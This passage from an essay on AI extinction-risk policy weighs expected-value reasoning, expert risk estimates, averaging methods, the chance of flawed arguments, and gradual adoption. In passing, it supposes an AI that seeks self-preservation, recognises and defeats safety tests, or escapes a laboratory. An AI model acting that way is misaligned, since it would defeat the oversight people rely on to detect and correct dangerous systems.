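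Other critics suspect that the rules would mainly protect the companies that helped write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his September proposals all benefited Anthropic. One would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose fines. Evaluators who depend on a company for access, and may hope to work there, are in a much weaker position.

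Sacks has the opposite worry. In October he said that an AI safety bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a threshold that smaller companies will reach as computing gets cheaper.

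The suspicion fits some of these rules better than others. Paperwork and audits cost a start-up more, relative to its size, than they cost Anthropic, so a low threshold could protect the leading companies from competition. A power to block dangerous training would most restrict the companies that train the most powerful models, including Anthropic. Congress could reduce the problem by raising the threshold as computing gets cheaper and by having the government choose and pay the evaluators. The regulator would then be more independent of the companies, but still accountable only to Americans.

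## Does the verdict survive uncertainty about the probability?

A government that set a limit on extinction risk would still have to judge whether a given AI was within it, and estimates of the risk run from almost zero to 99%. But in a single yes-or-no choice judged by expected value, only the average probability matters, so a verdict on a 5% risk still holds when the probability is uncertain but averages 5%.

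Going ahead is worth (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of extinction and B is the value of success. If p could take several values, and B is the same for all of them, the average over those values is

(1 − average p) × B.

Someone who is sure the risk is 5% should therefore make the same choice as someone who thinks it is equally likely to be zero or 10%. Each expects five out of 100 such gambles to end in extinction.

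This is almost true even when the choice is how long to run a risk. In Jones's first model, a planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1% and never runs it if the risk is 2%. The model still gives an answer to a planner who can't tell which risk is right. A planner who thinks the two are equally likely would run the AI for about seven and a half years, compared with 6.7 years for one who is certain the risk is 1.5%. The small difference arises because each year of survival makes the lower risk more likely.

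### What the estimates refer to

In 2023, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% to either human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment, a question that 1,321 people answered, according to Kestin and Soares. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) puts median forecasts for extinction alone at around 5% and says a wider catastrophe, such as permanent loss of control, is significantly more likely. If so, the researchers' figure for extinction alone would be below 5%.

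Amateur and professional forecasters tend to give lower probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which forecasters with strong records and AI specialists exchanged arguments for months, but the two groups' estimates were still far apart at the end.

Some individual estimates from 2026 are much higher. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives about even odds that everyone dies. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he says he is "not claiming precision" and that the number reflects several unresolved fundamental debates. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reports an estimate of one in three from Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. *ASI existential risk* quotes a less specific figure from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI.

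| Who | Probability | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with strong records, 2022 (median) | 0.38% | AI causes extinction | By 2100 |
| AI specialists in the same tournament (median) | 3% | AI causes extinction | By 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% median, 16.2% mean | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None given |
| Bengio | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
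| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Turner, October 2026 | 33% | AI kills humanity | 10 years |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None given |

Timothy Gowers wrote about the subject the same month and emphasised how unsure he was. He had joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. His case for that work holds despite his uncertainty, because cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves the same number of expected lives whether it starts at 1% or 50%. But whether to build the AI does depend on the starting level.

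The disagreement seems to come from different views of what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off. The other expects advanced AI to act as an agent that tries to preserve itself. Field cites individual estimates of the risk ranging from effectively zero, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99%, by Roman Yampolskiy.

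The least worried experts in Field's survey also knew the least about AI safety research. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn the arguments. Only 21% of the whole sample had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Field emailed 1,090 people and about a tenth replied, so the sample may not represent AI experts well.

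### Two kinds of average

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two estimates of the risk, 0.1% and 20%. Their arithmetic mean is about 10%, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1.4%. Jones's cutoff for an AI that brings fast growth but no extra years of life is 4.9%, so building it would be acceptable using the geometric mean but not the arithmetic mean.

For one person who is unsure which of two theories is right, the arithmetic mean of the theories' probabilities is correct. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.1% under the first theory and 20% under the second, and imagine 1,000 worlds like ours, with each theory true in half of them. The expected number of extinctions is 0.5 in the first 500 worlds and 100 in the second 500, or about 10% overall. Using the geometric mean would give about 14 extinctions instead of about 100.

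The case for a geometric mean is stronger for combining the opinions of several people, some of whom may be careless or exaggerating, because it limits the influence of one very high answer. But it gives far too much influence to a very low one. If nine experts say 10% and a tenth says one in a billion, the geometric mean drops to 1.6%, and a single answer of zero would make it zero whatever the others said.

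Aaronson's joking estimate of 2% was the geometric mean of 50% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of the same two numbers is 25%, more than ten times his Faust parameter.

The arithmetic mean is also very sensitive to a small chance that a pessimist is right. Someone who is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1%, but gives Irving's 50% estimate a 10% chance of being right, has an average of about 5.1%, just over the 4.9% cutoff. To go ahead under that cutoff, one has to be more than 90% sure that the pessimists are wrong, or think that they are wrong in a way that still leaves the risk low.

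### When the argument itself is wrong

A risk estimate can also fail because the reasoning behind it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report really gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

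Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of a flawed argument adds a risk of one in a million. The overall risk is then about a thousand times the reported figure.

One in 1,000 may be too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. By one statistical estimate that Ord and colleagues cite, journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The flaw can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another required metric ones.

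The most relevant example is the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Its designers at Los Alamos expected four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Physicists at the same laboratory had earlier concluded that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. With the same illustrative figures of one in 1,000 for a flaw in their reasoning and one in 1,000 for ignition given a flaw, the risk at Trinity would have been one in a million, not far below the limit of three in a million attributed to Compton.

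For particle colliders, the chance of a mistake in the risk calculation can be much larger than the calculated risk. The main calculation on strangelets at Brookhaven took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would leave a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of CERN's collider, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

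Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. With no plausible mechanism either way, they say, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

The correction for possible error is usually less important for AI, because most estimates of the risk are already high. Ord and colleagues note that an error term of the size found in physics might change an estimate of around 10% to 10.001%. Arguments about AI are much less secure than those in physics, but a mistake in them could make the true risk either higher or lower than estimated.

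The exception is an estimate close to zero. Someone who is 90% sure that LeCun is right, and would otherwise accept the researchers' median of 5%, should put the risk at 0.5%. That is far above Stuart Russell's proposed limit of one in 100 million a year, but only about a tenth of Jones's 4.9%. So an argument that the risk is near zero can't by itself show that AI meets a very strict limit, because the argument might be wrong. But that possibility doesn't make AI too dangerous by the standards of most of the economic models.

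Gowers gives an example of how such arguments can fail. In early 2025 his main reason for not worrying was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now says his old objections were the kind that occur to people when they first consider the subject, and that others answered them long ago. Losing a bad argument for safety should have made him less confident that the danger was negligible, though it doesn't make the danger likely.

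### Planning for the worst plausible risk

Many people prefer known odds to unknown ones, even when the average odds are the same. If drawing a red ball wins a prize, they would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mix of the two. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. Expected-value calculations leave it out because they use only the average odds.

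Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, starts from the conflicting predictions experts make about AI and asks which of them a planner should use. In one general rule, the planner calculates the expected value of a policy under every plausible probability and then combines the extremes:

value = α × (worst expected value) + (1 − α) × (best expected value).

The number α measures the planner's caution. At α = 1 the planner considers only the worst plausible probability. If plausible risks run from 0.1% to 20%, this planner treats the risk as 20% and refuses to build because it exceeds the 4.9% cutoff. At α = 0.5 the planner treats the risk as about 10%, which is the arithmetic mean again, and still refuses. The planner refuses at any α above about a quarter.

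The verdict under the worst-case rule depends heavily on who decides which estimates are plausible. If the list includes Yampolskiy's 99%, the rule forbids building even under Bostrom's 97% cutoff. If the list stops at 20%, the rule still permits building under Jones's 29% cutoff for an AI that also halves mortality. The rule also needs to cover the worst case for *not* building, such as pandemics that AI might have prevented, because assuming the worst about AI and the average about everything else biases the decision against AI.

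The method of combining estimates often matters less than the cutoff. For equal weights on 0.1% and 20%, the verdicts are:

| Method | Risk to use | Cutoff of 1% (Binder) | Cutoff of 4.9% (Jones, wealth only) | Cutoff of 29% (Jones, wealth and health) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 1.4% | Refuse | Build | Build |
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | Refuse | Refuse | Build |
| Worst case | 20% | Refuse | Refuse | Build |

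Mudekereza also considers a planner who fears that *all* the experts are wrong. The planner imagines an adversary, Nature, who picks the probabilities that do the most harm but pays a penalty for straying from beliefs the planner finds plausible. The value of a policy is the lowest that Nature can make

expected welfare + λ × distance from the nearest plausible belief.

A smaller λ lowers the penalty and makes the planner more fearful. Suppose success is worth twice the status quo and the planner finds only one estimate plausible. Without this fear, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. That cutoff drops to about 27% if λ equals the value of the status quo, and to about 12% if λ is half that value.

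So far this is a reasonable way to be careful, but Mudekereza's main result is that a planner who can choose which of the experts' beliefs to count as plausible will pick one expert's belief and ignore the rest. Adding beliefs can lower a policy's worst-case score but never raise it, and a blend of two beliefs never scores better than the more favourable of the two. In a simple choice between building AI and not building it, the planner would select the expert with the lowest estimate of the risk, which nobody worried about error should want, because that estimate makes the best available policy look best.

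Mudekereza shows that averaging becomes possible again under stricter conditions. One is that there is at least one belief all the experts find plausible, which probably isn't true of LeCun and Yampolskiy.

### Waiting to find out

Uncertainty matters most in practice when people can learn more before deciding. With equal weights on 0.1% and 20%, the average risk is 10%, which is above the 4.9% cutoff, so refusing is the better choice. If a perfect test could reveal which probability is right, people could build at 0.1% and refuse at 20%. On average, this would leave them about 2.5% better off than refusing outright, equivalent to a year of life for someone with 40 years left. The test would have no value if everybody already knew the risk was exactly 10%.

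No such test exists, and the safety tests in Bostrom's model would fail if a dangerous AI could recognise them. But society can also learn by adopting a technology gradually. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. If the technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that adopted it won't be able to switch back.

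In the model, each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. If a coming disaster has a yearly arrival rate of λ (a different λ from Mudekereza's), each such year multiplies the odds by e<sup>−λ</sup>. With a 10% chance at the start and a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance drops to about 4% after ten years and 1.5% after 20. A sector should adopt the technology once its extra output is worth more than the expected loss from getting stuck with the technology after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors therefore go first, and adoption usually speeds up only after people have become fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

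Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that a technology with faster growth should often spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so faster growth also means a bigger potential disaster. Faster growth also makes future output more valuable relative to present output, so a short delay sacrifices comparatively little. The result holds when the damage would exceed the benefits, and only after some initial period. Even so, it is a good reason to doubt that enormous benefits automatically justify hurrying. In the model, companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector or, if that isn't feasible, a ban in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

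The model fits misuse of AI better than extinction. It assumes people can still choose technologies after a disaster, and keeping AI out of hospitals or schools would not stop a superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory. Ten years without a disaster from weaker systems might also be little evidence that a much stronger one is safe. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. If people discover harms mainly by using it, slower adoption also slows learning, and adopting quickly can be better where the decision can be reversed.

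Irving wants a pause now, and he doubts that the main disagreements will end before it is too late to change course. If they do last that long, the case for a pause has to rest on reducing the risk rather than on finding out how large it is. Safety research might reduce the risk even while experts still disagree about the probability.

### Large benefits and large dangers come together

So far, the value of success has been the same whatever the risk. Jones warns that the two are probably linked, because the AI that could raise living standards the most is also the most likely to threaten everyone. If so, multiplying the average benefit by the average chance of survival overstates the expected benefit.

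For example, suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. AI may turn out weak, adding nothing to the status quo and carrying a 0.1% risk. Or it may turn out powerful, making life 24% better with a 20% risk. The average benefit is 12% and the average risk about 10%, so a careless calculation gives 0.9 × 1.12, or about 1.008 times the status quo, and favours building. The correct calculation averages the two cases separately:

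½ × 0.999 × 1.00 + ½ × 0.80 × 1.24 ≈ 0.996.

This is slightly worse than the status quo, so it favours refusing. The numbers are only illustrative, and with larger benefits both calculations would favour building.

Arguments for accepting the risk often combine forecasts that don't belong together. A developer can't take the low risk from sceptics who think AI will remain an ordinary tool and the cures for most diseases from enthusiasts who think it will surpass every scientist, because each forecast comes with its own risk. Someone who finds the sceptics convincing should also expect much smaller benefits, so the highest risk worth accepting is lower too.

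The link isn't perfect, though. AI that works only on narrow medical problems might extend lives without being able to threaten anyone. A powerful AI might also be good at safety research, as Bostrom hopes. And people could stop if they found out that AI was powerful before they had to accept most of the risk.

### Whether to use such numbers at all

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from records of millions of them, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the theory of gravity. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable records or theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor think these forecasts are guesses that only look precise.

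A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much either. Suppose the true chance of a rare event is 0.1%. A forecaster who always says 1% will seem about as accurate as one who always says 0.1%, because the event hardly ever happens. It would take hundreds of similar questions to tell them apart, and a tenfold difference is enough to move an estimate across a cutoff.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the best reply by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in 1986. The engineers who had warned against launching had no large statistical trials behind them either. The paper argues that people have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options. Going ahead with AI also relies on a probability, because anyone who builds it for the wealth alone and accepts Jones's cutoff of 4.9% is acting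 as though the risk is lower than that.

In 2009 Aaronson said that, for all he knew, human-level AI might be thousands of years away, and he thought he was being radically uncertain. He later realised that he had demanded proof only from people who expected dramatic change. He concluded that ignorance doesn't justify acting as if everything will stay roughly the same.

The reply shows that nobody can avoid relying on a probability, but it gives no reason to trust any particular number. It also applies to someone who wants to ban superintelligence, because the decision to give up its possible cures relies on a probability too.

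Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates. This is good advice for many decisions. Better defences against engineered viruses and outside inspection of AI companies are probably worthwhile whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%. But the advice can't settle whether to build superintelligence, because under a cutoff of 4.9%, building it would be acceptable at a risk of 0.1% but not at 20%.
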